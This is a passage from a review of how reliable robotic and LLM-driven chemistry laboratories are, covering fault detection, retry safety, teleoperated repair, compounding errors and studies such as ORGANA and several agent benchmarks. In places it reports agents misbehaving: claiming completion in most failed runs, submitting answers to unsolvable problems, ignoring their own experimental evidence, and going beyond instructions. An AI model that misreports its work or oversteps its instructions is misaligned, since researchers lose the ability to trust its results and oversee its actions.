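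The benchmark pairs situations in which the goal and the rule are the same but the evidence calls for different actions. A robot that has only learned a sequence of steps will get one of the two wrong. Similarly, when a robot loads a centrifuge, the second tube must go opposite the first to balance the machine, so if the first tube ends up in the wrong slot, the correct slot for the second changes too.

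In the first weighing tests, some robot-control models that turn images and instructions directly into movements picked up the wrong weight and transferred it successfully. A check like LIRA's, which tests only whether the object is in place, could miss this error. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Its slow decisions also limited its practical use. The ten correct choices are encouraging, but a system that chose wrongly a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all ten right.

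Some choices also depend on something the camera can no longer see. In another *Labference* task, the robot puts a tube in a rack of identical tubes, someone moves the rack, and the robot has to fetch the same tube. It must remember the slot and find it in the rack's new position. If it takes the neighbouring tube instead, the grip can be perfect and the picture normal, but every later measurement will be of the wrong sample.

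## What happens when a step fails?

Recovery from a fault has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do, and making the repair. A camera can show that a vial has missed the rack, but the vial still has to be put back. If the pump sticks during a quinone run, a chemist might notice that the potential is wrong, trace the error to the pump, decide to rerun the solution rather than abandon the series, and free the pump.

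Software, an LLM or a person can do each part. The table shows who does what in four systems and in Wu and colleagues' teleoperation study.

| System | Noticing | Diagnosing | Deciding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORGANA | LLM, from the readings | Chemist | Chemist | Chemist fixes the equipment, and the robot repeats the experiment if asked |
| LIRA | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | Fixed program | Robot pushes the rack back, or a person turns it |
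| PUDA | Device software | LLM agent | LLM agent, with human approval if the laboratory requires it | Devices, through commands that engineers have reviewed |
| Self-Building Labs | Sensor conditions in a stored script | Script for known faults, LLM agent for others | Script or LLM agent | Robot, with a person's help if the agent gets stuck |
| Teleoperation study | Researchers, who staged the faults | Mostly the researchers | Participants | Participants, through a robot arm |

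### Comparing the result with the expectation

ORGANA's troubleshooting depends on the expected outcome the chemist gave at the start. For the quinone, the chemist expected the potential to become more negative as the pH rose. After the machines finish all 19 actions, the software gives the LLM a description of the experiment and the measured results, followed by the question, "Do the actual outcomes of the experiment match the expected outcomes?" The LLM must answer yes or no, then explain.

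In an example from Darvish and colleagues, the potential rose from −0.681 volts at pH 4.83 to −0.492 volts at pH 5.96. The LLM classed the pH as close enough to 6 but rejected the result because the potential had risen. ORGANA then sent the chemist a message: "Observations don't make sense. Any feedback on the experiment?"

The LLM had detected and described the problem but not diagnosed it. It receives only the recorded values, which don't show whether a tube has come loose. The pH was right, but at the slope ORGANA measured in its full experiments, about −61 millivolts per pH unit, the potential should have been about −0.75 volts. The reading was off by a quarter of a volt, so the fault was probably in the quinone, the electrode or the scan rather than the buffer. For example, if the pump had delivered the buffer but no quinone, the pH would still be right, and the software would still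 calculate a potential from the scan. A chemist at the bench could check this by looking at the tubing.

The chemist's reply goes into the prompt for the next experiment, so the LLM can repeat the solution or move on. But if the pump sticks in the first minute, the machines still polish, scan and transfer liquid for the next quarter of an hour, because the LLM doesn't compare anything until the end.

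The LLM may be less accurate if it has to answer yes or no before working through the numbers. But when Yuan and colleagues had a model reason first about whether to ask for help, their robot asked nearly every time.

A wrong result can pass the check if it looks plausible. Suppose the potential at pH 5.96 had been −0.70 volts, which is 50 millivolts from the right value. It would still fit the chemist's trend because it is more negative than the previous reading, but the slope between the two points would be about −17 millivolts per pH unit instead of −61. The LLM may be able to supply the theoretical slope, but the chemist didn't include it in the expectation. If the chemist had given a range for the slope, ordinary code could have caught the error. The wrong bottle of quinone would be harder to catch, because many quinones follow the same trend. In the user study, ORGANA missed one of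 eight planted errors.

The chemist's expectation can also be wrong. The potential of this quinone should stop changing above about pH 11, so if the series continued to pH 12 and 13, correct readings would not match the expectation. ORGANA would report a problem, and the chemist might start adjusting equipment that was working properly. Getting the direction of the trend wrong would cause more trouble, because correct readings would set off alerts and a fault that pushed the potential upwards would match the expectation.

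Still, it helps to compare results while there is time to repeat a measurement. When chemists did the same experiment by hand for the user study, one of them left something out, and the group noticed the mistake only when analysing the data.

### A fault or a real result?

A surprising measurement may be the discovery the chemist was looking for. Xu and colleagues argue that a laboratory monitor has to distinguish between execution faults, valid negative results, and ambiguous measurements. For example, a measurement may show no product because the pump failed, the reaction doesn't work, or the instrument can't detect the product.

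The review *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns against recording all failed steps as poor results. If the pump fails during a solvent test and the record shows a yield of zero, the optimisation program learns to avoid a solvent that it never properly tested.

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign that had both a measurement failure and a negative result. Their LLM agent sets up and supervises a program that chooses experiments. The program runs the repetitive work alone, and a monitoring system alerts the agent when something needs interpretation. The goal was to find a liquid mixture with a contact angle within 1° of 65°. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets a surface, and it shows how readily the liquid spreads. Partway through, the agent found and corrected the measurement failure. The campaign lowered the angle from 71.4°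 to 67.8° but no further. The agent concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing the mixture. Möller and colleagues consider this judgement correct.

This is one successful case, but LLMs can also rely too heavily on prior knowledge. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the measured results before giving them to LLM agents that were choosing experiments. The agents performed about as well as they did with unshuffled results, which suggests that they were relying on prior knowledge rather than on the data. An agent that makes so little use of measurements is unlikely to detect a wrong one.

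### Error messages and recovery branches

Many faults produce a device error message long before they affect a result. In PUDA, the device's driver returns the error to the agent with the command's status and any data. The agent can then check which machines are still connected, read their current state, and revise the next protocol. It can also reset a device, but only if engineers have reviewed a reset command for it. In the PUDA paper, Ren and colleagues describe this process but do not report how often it works.

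Error messages often describe a symptom rather than a cause. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a pipetting robot that reports "no liquid detected". The well may be empty, the plate may be out of position, or the sensor may have had a momentary fault. Retrying would help if the sensor had a momentary fault, but it wouldn't fix an empty well, and if the plate has moved, the tip could hit the plastic. A system without rules for when to retry and when to stop may stop entirely or continue unsafely.

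Bai and colleagues prepare for known problems in advance. When their agent learns a physical skill, such as putting a plate into an instrument, it tries a movement, reads the cameras and force sensors, and adjusts. This is too slow for a chemical workflow, so once a procedure works repeatedly, the agent writes a Python script with fixed actions, sensor conditions and recovery branches for particular problems. For instance, if a plate touches the edge of its holder on the way down, the robot can stop, shift sideways, and continue when the force drops. The agent takes over again only if the sensors detect a situation that the script doesn't cover.

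Stored branches are faster than fresh reasoning, and people can test them before relying on them. But a branch is useless if no sensor detects the problem. Bai and colleagues found that some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether a command had worked. The arm could insert parts precisely only when it had force and torque sensors, because the cameras couldn't show how the parts were touching. Some agents also disagreed and kept exchanging messages until a person stepped in.

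Silent failures are a particular problem in pipetting, where an operator may notice an empty well only much later. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a monitor for the Opentrons OT-2, a common pipetting robot. The group planted three kinds of fault: the robot dispensed too little, drew up no liquid, or had no tip. AEGIS caught these faults and halted the robot after an average of 13.3 seconds. It caught the short dispenses with water as well as with red and yellow dye, which is encouraging because water is hard to see. The timing comes from only nine paused runs, and all the faults were deliberate, so these runs don't show how often AEGIS would stop a robot that was working properly. After a stop, someone also has to decide whether to continue with a partly filled plate.

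### When is it safe to try again?

Web programs often repeat a failed request automatically, because loading a page twice usually does no harm. Repeating a laboratory command can do harm, because the first attempt may already have changed the sample. Suppose ORGANA's pump adds 2 mL of quinone solution, but the confirmation never reaches the computer. If the software repeats the command, the beaker contains 4 mL of quinone solution in a total of 12 mL, instead of 2 mL in 10 mL, and the quinone concentration rises from 2 to 3.3 millimolar. The redox potential should barely change, so comparing it with the chemist's expectation would probably not reveal the mistake. In a synthesis, the same mistake could double the dose of a reagent that releases heat.

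Xu and colleagues recommend labelling each operation by what repeating it would do. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing, such as looking at a beaker. It is *compensable* if the laboratory can undo it, or discard the sample and make another. A *sample-consuming* operation is irreversible. The same robot can perform all three kinds, so a laboratory can't label everything a robot does as safe to retry.

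| Action | What a repeat could do | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Read the pH again | Very little, if the probe is clean | Rinse the probe |
| Photograph a fluorescent sample again | Bleach the dye or harm living cells | Check the total light exposure |
| Add 2 mL of quinone solution again | Raise the concentration by two-thirds | Weigh the beaker |
| Draw more reagent with a used pipette tip | Contaminate the stock and every later sample | Fit a new tip |
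| Heat a reaction for another 30 minutes | Change or destroy the product | Read the temperature log |
| Make the sample again | Use up scarce material | Start a new sample record |

A measurement before the retry can often show whether the pump should add more. If the beaker is about 2 g heavier than before, the quinone solution has arrived and the pump should not add more. If it is only 1.2 g heavier, the pump can add the missing 0.8 mL. Ren and colleagues describe a similar loop for dispensing viscous liquids, in which an agent reads the weight after each addition and adjusts the next one. This works well when the dose is too small, but the pump can't remove excess quinone from a mixture.

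Making a new sample avoids the double dose but complicates the records. The replacement has its own history, so Xu and colleagues want it to have its own entry. Otherwise, the report might combine the pH of one solution with the potential of another.

Delayed messages can cause a similar mix-up. In Möller and colleagues' contact-angle test, the instrument's replies had no identifying number, so the software ran one experiment at a time and checked that each reply named the requested mixture.

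### Repair by remote control

Sometimes the robot has to pick up an object that no stored procedure covers. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the University of Nottingham, tested whether people could pick up such objects by teleoperation. In their November 2026 study, participants controlled a six-jointed arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device with a knob the user can push, pull, tilt and twist. They watched through a camera on the robot's wrist.

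The researchers staged three faults:

- **Process interruption:** The robot had stopped in the middle of a transfer, and the participant had to finish moving a vial from one holder to another.
- **Initialisation error:** A vial holder was missing from its place, and the participant had to find it and put it back.
- **Escalated fault:** The gripper had dropped a vial, and the participant had to tilt the arm, pick up the vial and deliver it to a holder.

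They also compared two ways of controlling the arm. In the coupled mode, the knob controlled all three directions of movement and all three rotations. In the decoupled mode, separate keys controlled two of the rotations and the knob controlled the rest.

Six men with little experience of teleoperation completed 86 trials, half in each mode. A trial counted as successful only if the participant finished the task without colliding, triggering a force-based stop, overextending the arm or leaving the permitted area. Overall, participants succeeded in 70.5 percent of trials in the coupled mode and 80.4 percent in the decoupled mode. For the interrupted transfer, the success rate was 71 percent in the coupled mode and 86 percent in the decoupled mode. The vial fitted tightly in its holder, so even a small unintended twist of the wrist could create enough friction to stop the robot. Wu and colleagues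 report increases of 6 percent for the missing holder and 22 percent for the dropped vial.

These success rates are only a rough guide. If the increases for the separate faults are in percentage points, they average about 14, which doesn't match the overall difference of 9.9. A 10-point difference is also only four or five more successes in 43 trials, which could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on speed is stronger. Among successful trials, participants were on average 25.6 seconds faster in the decoupled mode, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14.2 to 36.6 seconds. The p-value of 0.031 is the lowest the test can give with six people, which implies that all six were faster. They also seemed to rotate the arm less, but this result was less certain, and the difference in how far the arm travelled was inconclusive.

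In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether showing people a path would help. Eight participants each made 12 attempts to steer the arm around obstacles and align a marker in the camera image with one on the bench. They made the first six attempts without guidance. The researchers then demonstrated a direct path and a longer one with intermediate stops, and the participants alternated between imitating the two.

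Successful attempts took an average of 77 seconds without guidance, 43 seconds with guidance along the direct path and 39 seconds with guidance along the longer one. The success rates were 64, 67 and 76 percent respectively, apparently based on seven of the eight participants. But every guided attempt came after six rounds of unguided practice, so we can't separate the effect of guidance from that of experience. Fewer than half of the first two practice attempts succeeded, but by the sixth everyone succeeded. Participants also didn't follow the longer path closely, moving the arm only 373 mm on average along a path of 755 mm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the practice effect and suggest varying the order in future studies.

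They also used the arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, sort glassware, throw away sharp waste and wipe a whiteboard. This demonstration shows the range of jobs a person can do remotely, but not how reliably. The arm can also cause new problems. For example, one command returned it to a neutral position, but the operator had to check that nothing was in the way.

The study tests only human repair. No LLM chose the experiment or diagnosed the faults, and nobody had to notice a fault during a long, unattended run. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare teleoperation with walking over and picking up the vial by hand, which would probably be quicker if the laboratory were safe to enter. Even after a successful repair, the experiment may not be able to continue, for example because the vial has leaked. *AI for Science in Space* calls for evidence that the sample's identity, its freedom from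 contamination and later measurements remain acceptable.

### How well do LLMs diagnose faults?

OpenAI tested whether models could diagnose failed experiments from written descriptions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Biologists with PhDs wrote three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures they had used. They introduced a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a sample in the wrong way, and described the failed result. The models had to identify and correct the mistake. OpenAI's o3 did best, but no model reached 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among 12 other PhD scientists. The models are old by now, but the low human score suggests that even experts struggle to diagnose a failed experiment from text alone.

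Video gives an LLM more information, at least in principle. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) created more than 20,000 simulated robot runs across over 70 laboratory tasks. Their program introduced faults by shifting the arm's target positions, changing physical properties such as friction, or altering the order of steps. The table shows how often three models answered correctly.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-VL, before training on faults | LabRobFail's trained version of Qwen3-VL |
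|---|---|---|---|
| Did something fail? | 52.3% | 59.5% | 90.8% |
| When did it fail? | 15.9% | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| How serious was it? | 47.1% | 47.8% | 83.2% |
| What kind of failure was it? | 38.5% | 35.9% | 73.2% |

If about half the runs contained a failure, GPT-5.4 was little better than chance at noticing one. Training improved detection greatly, but the model was tested in the same simulated environments it had trained on, and an unfamiliar laboratory would probably be harder. GPT-5.4 is also older than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Self-Building Labs.

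The test of proposed repairs is less informative because it measures how closely the model's wording overlaps with reference answers built from templates, and the trained model had learned from similar answers. When the trained model supervised other robot-control models, it raised their success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points, which is better evidence, although this too was in simulation.

GPT-5.4's 52 percent and the 80 percent that people achieved with the SpaceMouse come from different tasks, so they don't show that people are better at recovery. Wu and colleagues' participants knew that something had gone wrong and had a defined repair to make, whereas GPT-5.4 had to decide from images whether there was a fault at all. Adapting a procedure is another skill. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether models carry a change through the later steps of a protocol, but leaves the troubleshooting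 of real failures to future work.

In a real lab, people and agents may both help diagnose a failed step. In the VERID dilution test, the agent suspected poor mixing, and the operator found the cause on the video.

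## How reliable are long plans?

Recovering from one fault doesn't make a long experiment reliable. The quinone series takes 114 actions, so even a small failure rate per action can spoil most runs.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose every step succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure in one step doesn't make a failure in another more or less likely. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

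$$P = p^n$$

If each action succeeds 99 percent of the time, all 19 actions for one solution succeed about 83 percent of the time, and all 114 actions in a full run succeed only about 32 percent of the time. For 90 percent of full runs to succeed, no more than about one action in 1,080 could fail.

Repairs help a great deal. If the system or a person repairs a share *r* of the failures, the chance that the whole plan succeeds becomes

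$$P = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

With 99 percent per step and seven in eight failures repaired, the full run succeeds about 87 percent of the time.

| Success per step | 19 steps, no repairs | 114 steps, no repairs | 114 steps, seven in eight failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38% | 0.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 32% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% | 99% |

ORGANA caught seven of the eight errors planted in its user study. That is a very rough basis for a repair rate, because the sample is small and somebody still has to fix each error the system catches.

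The formula also assumes that the repair comes as soon as a step fails. ORGANA checks the result only after all 19 actions, so its usual remedy is to measure the solution again, repeating all 19 actions, any of which can fail. Suppose the check catches seven in eight bad measurements and the robot repeats each rejected measurement until one passes. Each accepted measurement is then right about 97 percent of the time, and all six are right about 86 percent of the time. The robot makes about seven measurements per run instead of six. Late detection therefore adds about 17 minutes and barely lowers reliability, as long as enough quinone is left.

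An error does more damage in a synthesis than in a series of separate measurements, because each step uses the product of the one before. If a 114-step synthesis had to restart from the beginning whenever a final check failed, it would end with the right product about 79 percent of the time and take an average of two and a half attempts. Checks halfway through are therefore much more useful in a synthesis.

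### Steps that fail together

Real failures often share a cause. If 99.9 percent of a laboratory's actions succeed on nine days out of ten, but a badly fitted pump tube reduces this to 90.9 percent on the tenth, the average is still 99 percent. But about 80 percent of full runs succeed, rather than 32 percent, because most failures fall on the same few days.

Errors with a shared cause are harder to repair, though. On the tenth day, the robot repeats the measurement with the same loose tube, so the repair rate may be close to zero when the laboratory most needs repairs. A second LLM checking the work can also miss an error if both models misread the procedure in the same way. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents.

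A step can also leave behind a small problem that only matters later. *LabDex* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot-control models trained on demonstrations to operate an arm with a many-fingered hand. The best model succeeded 57 percent of the time on 26 single skills, such as grasping or pouring, with 50 trials per skill. In tasks that combined several skills, it completed an average of only 0.73 skills per trial.

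This is worse than multiplying the skills' success rates would suggest. If each skill succeeded 57 percent of the time and a trial ended at the first failure, the average number of skills completed would be 0.89 for a task with two skills and 1.08 for one with three. Part of the shortfall comes from the tasks, several of which begin with picking up an awkward object, such as a glass rod or a round-bottomed flask. But Tang and colleagues also found that performance often dropped after a successful grasp. For instance, the model was fairly good at picking up a funnel but much worse at inserting it into a flask. A crooked grip may count as a successful grasp and still make the next step fail.

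The percentages are weak evidence about ORGANA, because no LLM planned these tasks and ORGANA's arm uses motion-planning software instead of a learned control model.

Success rates also differed between skills, with the model succeeding in 92 percent of placing trials but only 12 percent of pressing trials. Such differences matter when deciding what to fix. Suppose polishing the electrode succeeds 90 percent of the time and each of the other 18 actions succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, which again averages 99 percent. A full run then succeeds about 31 percent of the time. Making one of the other actions perfect would raise this to 32 percent, while making polishing perfect would raise it to 58 percent.

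The formula treats all unrepaired failures alike, but some stop the robot, while others are silent and let it carry on to a complete but wrong report. If a system repairs every failure it notices but misses one in eight, all of the unsuccessful 13 percent of runs end with a report that looks normal. A chemist who sees only finished runs may come to trust the system more than the figures justify.

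### Plans the laboratory couldn't run

The calculations so far hold only if the plan is right. In *Stress-testing large language model agents in a robotic chemistry laboratory*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents could produce a usable plan for a laboratory with 45 workstations. Across 4,608 trials, only 3.3 percent of the workflows (about 150) were executable. The best system reached 28.1 percent. Only three of the executable workflows had more than 30 operations.

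The 28.1 percent matters more to a laboratory than the 3.3 percent, since nobody has to use the weaker systems. It is still a poor result, because a workflow can be executable and chemically wrong. However, the trials covered only 32 tasks, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Crucible* as workflow planning for catalysis. That is 144 trials per task, so the large total is better evidence of how consistent the results are on these tasks than of how well they apply to other kinds of chemistry.

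The agents also had up to five rounds of feedback, but they made only local adjustments to their plans. CLAIRify succeeded in correcting its plans with a verifier, probably because its mistakes were of a different kind. Its LLM could often fix an error by adding a missing property to one line. A workflow that sends a sample through the wrong series of workstations needs a new route, and an agent that changes one operation at a time may never find it.

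Agents can also fail to use feedback they have received. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes agents that disregarded the results of their own experiments in chemistry tasks.

Crucible tests newer models on related problems but doesn't repeat the stress test. It has 1,078 tasks across chemical research, from designing molecules to interpreting spectra, and gives agents 75 specialist tools. Liu and colleagues tested 14 models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B, but not the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. GLM-5.3 had the best overall score, 0.545 out of 1.

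Turning a written procedure into a structured protocol was the easiest type of task, with scores from 0.63 to 0.72. But these scores include partial credit for each correct field, such as an amount or a temperature. Like AutoLabs's best step score of 0.87, they don't measure how many protocols a robot could carry out from start to finish.

Choosing a series of experiments was harder. In this part of the benchmark, the agent picked reaction conditions, received the yield that chemists had measured under those conditions, and picked again until its budget ran out. The score compares the best yield it found with what random choices would have found:

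$$\text{score} = \frac{y - \bar y_{\text{rand}}}{y_{\text{max}} - \bar y_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here *y* is the highest yield the agent measured, *y*ₘₐₓ is the highest yield available, and *ȳ*ᵣₐₙd is the expected best yield from the same number of random experiments. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it found the best conditions.

Ling-3.0-Flash had the highest average score, 0.464, but ranked twelfth of 14 overall. In one family of reactions, the three models with the best overall scores started with XPhos or SPhos, two ligands that chemists often add to help a palladium catalyst. They rarely tried triphenylphosphine, although it gave the highest average yield in most of these tasks. General chemical knowledge probably helped the models choose a sensible first experiment, but it seems to have kept them from exploring the alternatives. More rounds of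 experiments would help only if the agent used the results to revise its choices.

### Operating the instrument and reading the data

An agent with an executable plan may handle the instrument well but misunderstand the results. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues had LLM agents run a microscope that maps a surface with a very fine tip. The models, which included GPT-4o, struggled with some basic tasks and with coordinating several tools. Models that did well on written questions about materials science could still be poor at running the instrument. Agents sometimes went beyond their instructions, which the researchers call "sleepwalking". GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are more useful for identifying types of failure than for estimating current failure rates.

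In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated measurement from analysis. They rebuilt 37 real physics experiments as virtual instruments. When an agent sets a voltage or a magnetic field, the software returns what the real device recorded at that setting, interpolating between recorded points where necessary. In one task, the agent must map an oxide surface, count its terraces and measure the height of the steps between them.

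Cai and colleagues tested ten model configurations five times on each task, for 1,850 runs in total. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and three OpenAI coding models from GPT-5.1-codex-max to GPT-5.3-codex, two of which ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents met 70 to 83 percent of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instrument and setting up a sweep of its values, but only 28 to 46 percent of the criteria for analysis. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5 percent of the missing points, and errors in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36 percent.

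The length of the session may be part of the reason. When the group skipped the measurements and gave the agents clean data files, analysis scores rose for every configuration tested. Opus 4.6 went from 46 percent at the end of a full session to 79 percent with clean files, and GPT-5.3-codex went from 44 to 81 percent.

The test can't distinguish between two plausible explanations for this. The agent may lose track of the physics after a long series of tool calls, or it may have collected incomplete or unsuitable data, in which case even a perfect analysis would fail. A laboratory could address the first problem by giving the finished data to a fresh agent, but the second would require better measurements.

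Real instruments would probably be harder. The virtual ones mostly leave out drift, and they omit hysteresis, in which an instrument's or sample's response depends on its earlier settings. They also don't penalize slow or wasteful measurements. An LLM graded the runs, and a second LLM that regraded 207 of them gave the same score 79 percent of the time. Newer models have since overtaken all ten configurations and may have closed some of the gap. The contrast between the two data conditions is less sensitive to the models' age than the absolute scores are, because it uses the same models on the same tasks.

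The interface in this test can require a person to approve each change to an instrument, but the group switched approval off so the runs could proceed unattended. Given where the errors occurred, a person who only approved instrument commands would have prevented few of them. Cai and colleagues recommend using such agents to take measurements while people oversee the interpretation.

### Nearly finished

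The most recent models show a similar gap between doing most of a job and completing it. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows carried out entirely on computers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average score, 87.9 out of 100, but fully completed only 20 of the 97 workflows (20.6 percent). Grok 4.6 completed the same share. The lowest completion rate was 3.1 percent.

Compounding errors could produce a gap of this size. If a workflow had 12 equally weighted parts and an agent got each one right 88 percent of the time, its average score would be 88, but it would get all 12 right only about 22 percent of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real workflows had different numbers of parts and the parts depended on each other.

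The agents' own reports were poor evidence of success. Among unsuccessful runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, 75.5 percent ended with language suggesting that the work was complete. Tool errors were also a poor warning sign, because they were common in successful runs too. A laboratory that called in a chemist only when the agent reported trouble would miss many of these failures.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which includes the still newer GPT-6 Astra, tested how well agents could reproduce published computational research. The median score was about 73 percent for building the model and 74 percent for running it, but 40 percent for validating the paper's claims. In a task on designing an optical chip component, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 41.9 percent for validation.

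Crucible gives some idea of how such errors arise. In one chemistry calculation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight computations, and the software rejected four because they would have exceeded the time limit. The agent recognised that the other four weren't enough, but it estimated the missing value anyway and submitted an energy twice the correct one. Liu and colleagues also included seven molecular design problems with no solution, where the right answer was to report that none existed. The agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, some after concluding that one of the requirements was impossible to meet.

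These digital failures don't directly predict how often robots will fail. Robots can also spill liquids and drop vials, but a laboratory procedure may be much more routine than a research problem. The need for a strict definition of success still applies. *BioAgent* (2026), a system for laboratory protocols, counts a task as successful only if the robot achieves every mandatory outcome in the right order and respects all the constraints throughout. By that standard, a run fails if it contaminates the stock solution, even if it then produces the right final number.

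Zhu and Cai cite a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which agents that sometimes completed a task were much less likely to complete it in every one of several attempts. An agent that completes a task 80 percent of the time, for example, will complete it eight times in a row only about 17 percent of the time.

Zhu and Cai raise a related concern about the time horizon, a common measure of AI progress. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the time a person would need to do tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. Most laboratories would want a much higher success rate. If the risk of failure stayed constant from minute to minute, a system with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would reach a 99 percent success rate only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

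### ORGANA's completed runs

ORGANA did very well compared with these results, carrying out the 114-action quinone series on a real bench. At the average speeds Darvish and colleagues measured, a series takes about 130 minutes when the actions run one at a time and 103 minutes when they overlap, not counting planning.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of electrochemistry runs. It reports slopes from three experiments but elsewhere says there were two runs. Three runs would total 342 actions, and two would total 228.

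The difference between two and three flawless runs matters because the sample is so small. If each action succeeded 99 percent of the time and nobody repaired anything, two flawless runs in a row would happen about 10 percent of the time, and three about 3 percent. Three would be fairly good evidence that the actions were more reliable than 99 percent, while two could more easily be luck.

Even so, neither number comes close to establishing a low failure rate for complete runs. If a run fails with probability *q*, the chance of *m* successes in a row is

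$$(1-q)^m$$

A common convention sets the upper limit on the failure rate *q* at the value where a perfect record would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. After three successes and no failures, that limit is about 63 percent, because a system that fails that often would still succeed three times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

| Successful runs, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
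|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three successes are too few to tell whether ORGANA fails 63 percent of the time or 1 percent. We would expect three successes if the rate were 1 percent, so the 63 percent figure doesn't mean that ORGANA probably fails that often.

Counting the 342 actions instead of the runs makes the sample look much larger but adds no information about the full run. None of the actions failed, so by the same convention the failure rate per action could be as high as about 0.9 percent. At that rate, a run of 114 actions would again have a 63 percent chance of failing. Counting actions also treats each one as a separate trial, although the same arm polished the same electrode each time.

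All these figures hold only if the successful runs were unaided and the group reported every attempt. Someone may have made a repair by hand during a completed run, and according to the published log, the system called a person at least once. An estimate of how often a new user could expect a result would also have to count runs the group abandoned during development as failures. Zhu and Cai treat a single completed run as useful evidence that something is feasible, but not of how often it will succeed.

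The measurements provide some reassurance about silent errors. The three slopes were within 0.8 millivolts per pH unit of one another, so a large mistake in only one run would probably have stood out. Comparing the slopes would not reveal a fault that affected all three runs in the same way, such as a miscalibrated pH probe. The same kind of comparison is weak for solubility because there were only two runs.

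It would take 59 successful runs in a row to show with the same confidence that a quinone series fails less than 5 percent of the time. Those runs would require about 100 hours of machine time and 354 prepared solutions, and a single failure would increase the number of runs needed to 93. Few research groups would use their equipment this way, which helps explain the appeal of simulated laboratories such as *ChemWorld* (2026), where researchers can replay an experiment under controlled conditions. Simulation can cheaply provide hundreds of repetitions, but it can't reproduce faults it doesn't model. A working laboratory could gradually build a record of physical runs by logging every run it starts, including those it abandons and those a person has to rescue.

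## Does it help to keep a chemist in the loop?

A plan of 114 actions is much more likely to succeed if someone repairs most of the failures. In ORGANA, those repairs depend on the chemist who answers the alerts. Darvish and colleagues tried the system with eight chemists, and their study is good evidence that ORGANA saves chemists time, but much weaker evidence that they improve its results.

### Eight chemists, four conditions

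The volunteers were six men and two women from the University of Toronto's chemistry department, all in their twenties and early thirties. Their laboratory experience ranged from very little to 13 years, and none had used ORGANA before.

The chemists began with the manual condition. After a member of the ORGANA team demonstrated one quinone measurement, each chemist made three at randomly chosen pH values, doing by hand the polishing, mixing and measuring that the robot would otherwise do. In the CLAIRify condition, they typed a full instruction for every experiment, as they would have to if ORGANA couldn't plan. In the start-up condition, they answered ORGANA's opening questions, first by typing and then aloud. In the troubleshooting condition, ORGANA alerted them to a result that made no sense, and they told it how to proceed.

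| Condition | What the chemist did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Made three measurements | Over 30 minutes |
| CLAIRify | Typed instructions for six experiments | 17.65 minutes |
| ORGANA start-up, typed | Answered questions about a series of six | 7.35 minutes |
| ORGANA start-up, spoken | Answered the same questions aloud | 4.27 minutes |
| ORGANA troubleshooting | Responded to an alert | 1.30 minutes |

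Darvish and colleagues give two figures for the time saved, 80.3 percent in the abstract and 88.4 percent in the discussion. The second is for speech. They don't explain the first, but both fit a manual time of about 37 minutes. Typing took about 20 percent of that and speaking about 12 percent, so 80.3 percent is probably the saving for typing, although the abstract calls it an average. The average of the two modes would be about 84 percent. Adding the time for one alert reduces the savings to about 77 percent for typing and 85 percent for speech. (An earlier version of the paper gave shorter conversations, 6.4 and 3.3 minutes.)

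The comparison is uneven in ways that partly cancel out. The chemists made only three measurements by hand, while ORGANA was set up through conversation to make six. At the same pace, six by hand would have taken about 74 minutes, so ORGANA's advantage may be larger than reported. But ORGANA's times leave out adjusting the buffers, setting out the glassware and reading the report.

ORGANA saves the chemist's attention, but the experiment takes longer. Each measurement takes the robot about 17 minutes, even with overlapping actions, compared with about 12 minutes by hand.

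### Workload, accuracy and trust

The chemists filled in two standard questionnaires after the manual work and again after using ORGANA. The NASA Task Load Index has six questions about how demanding a task was, and the System Usability Scale has ten statements to agree or disagree with, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use."

The chemists reported half as much frustration with ORGANA as with the manual procedure, and about a quarter of the physical demand. They were also significantly keener to use ORGANA often than to repeat the manual procedure, and found it less complex, less inconsistent and less cumbersome. They didn't report a significant gain in efficiency. Darvish and colleagues suggest that this was because the chemists had done only half the series by hand.

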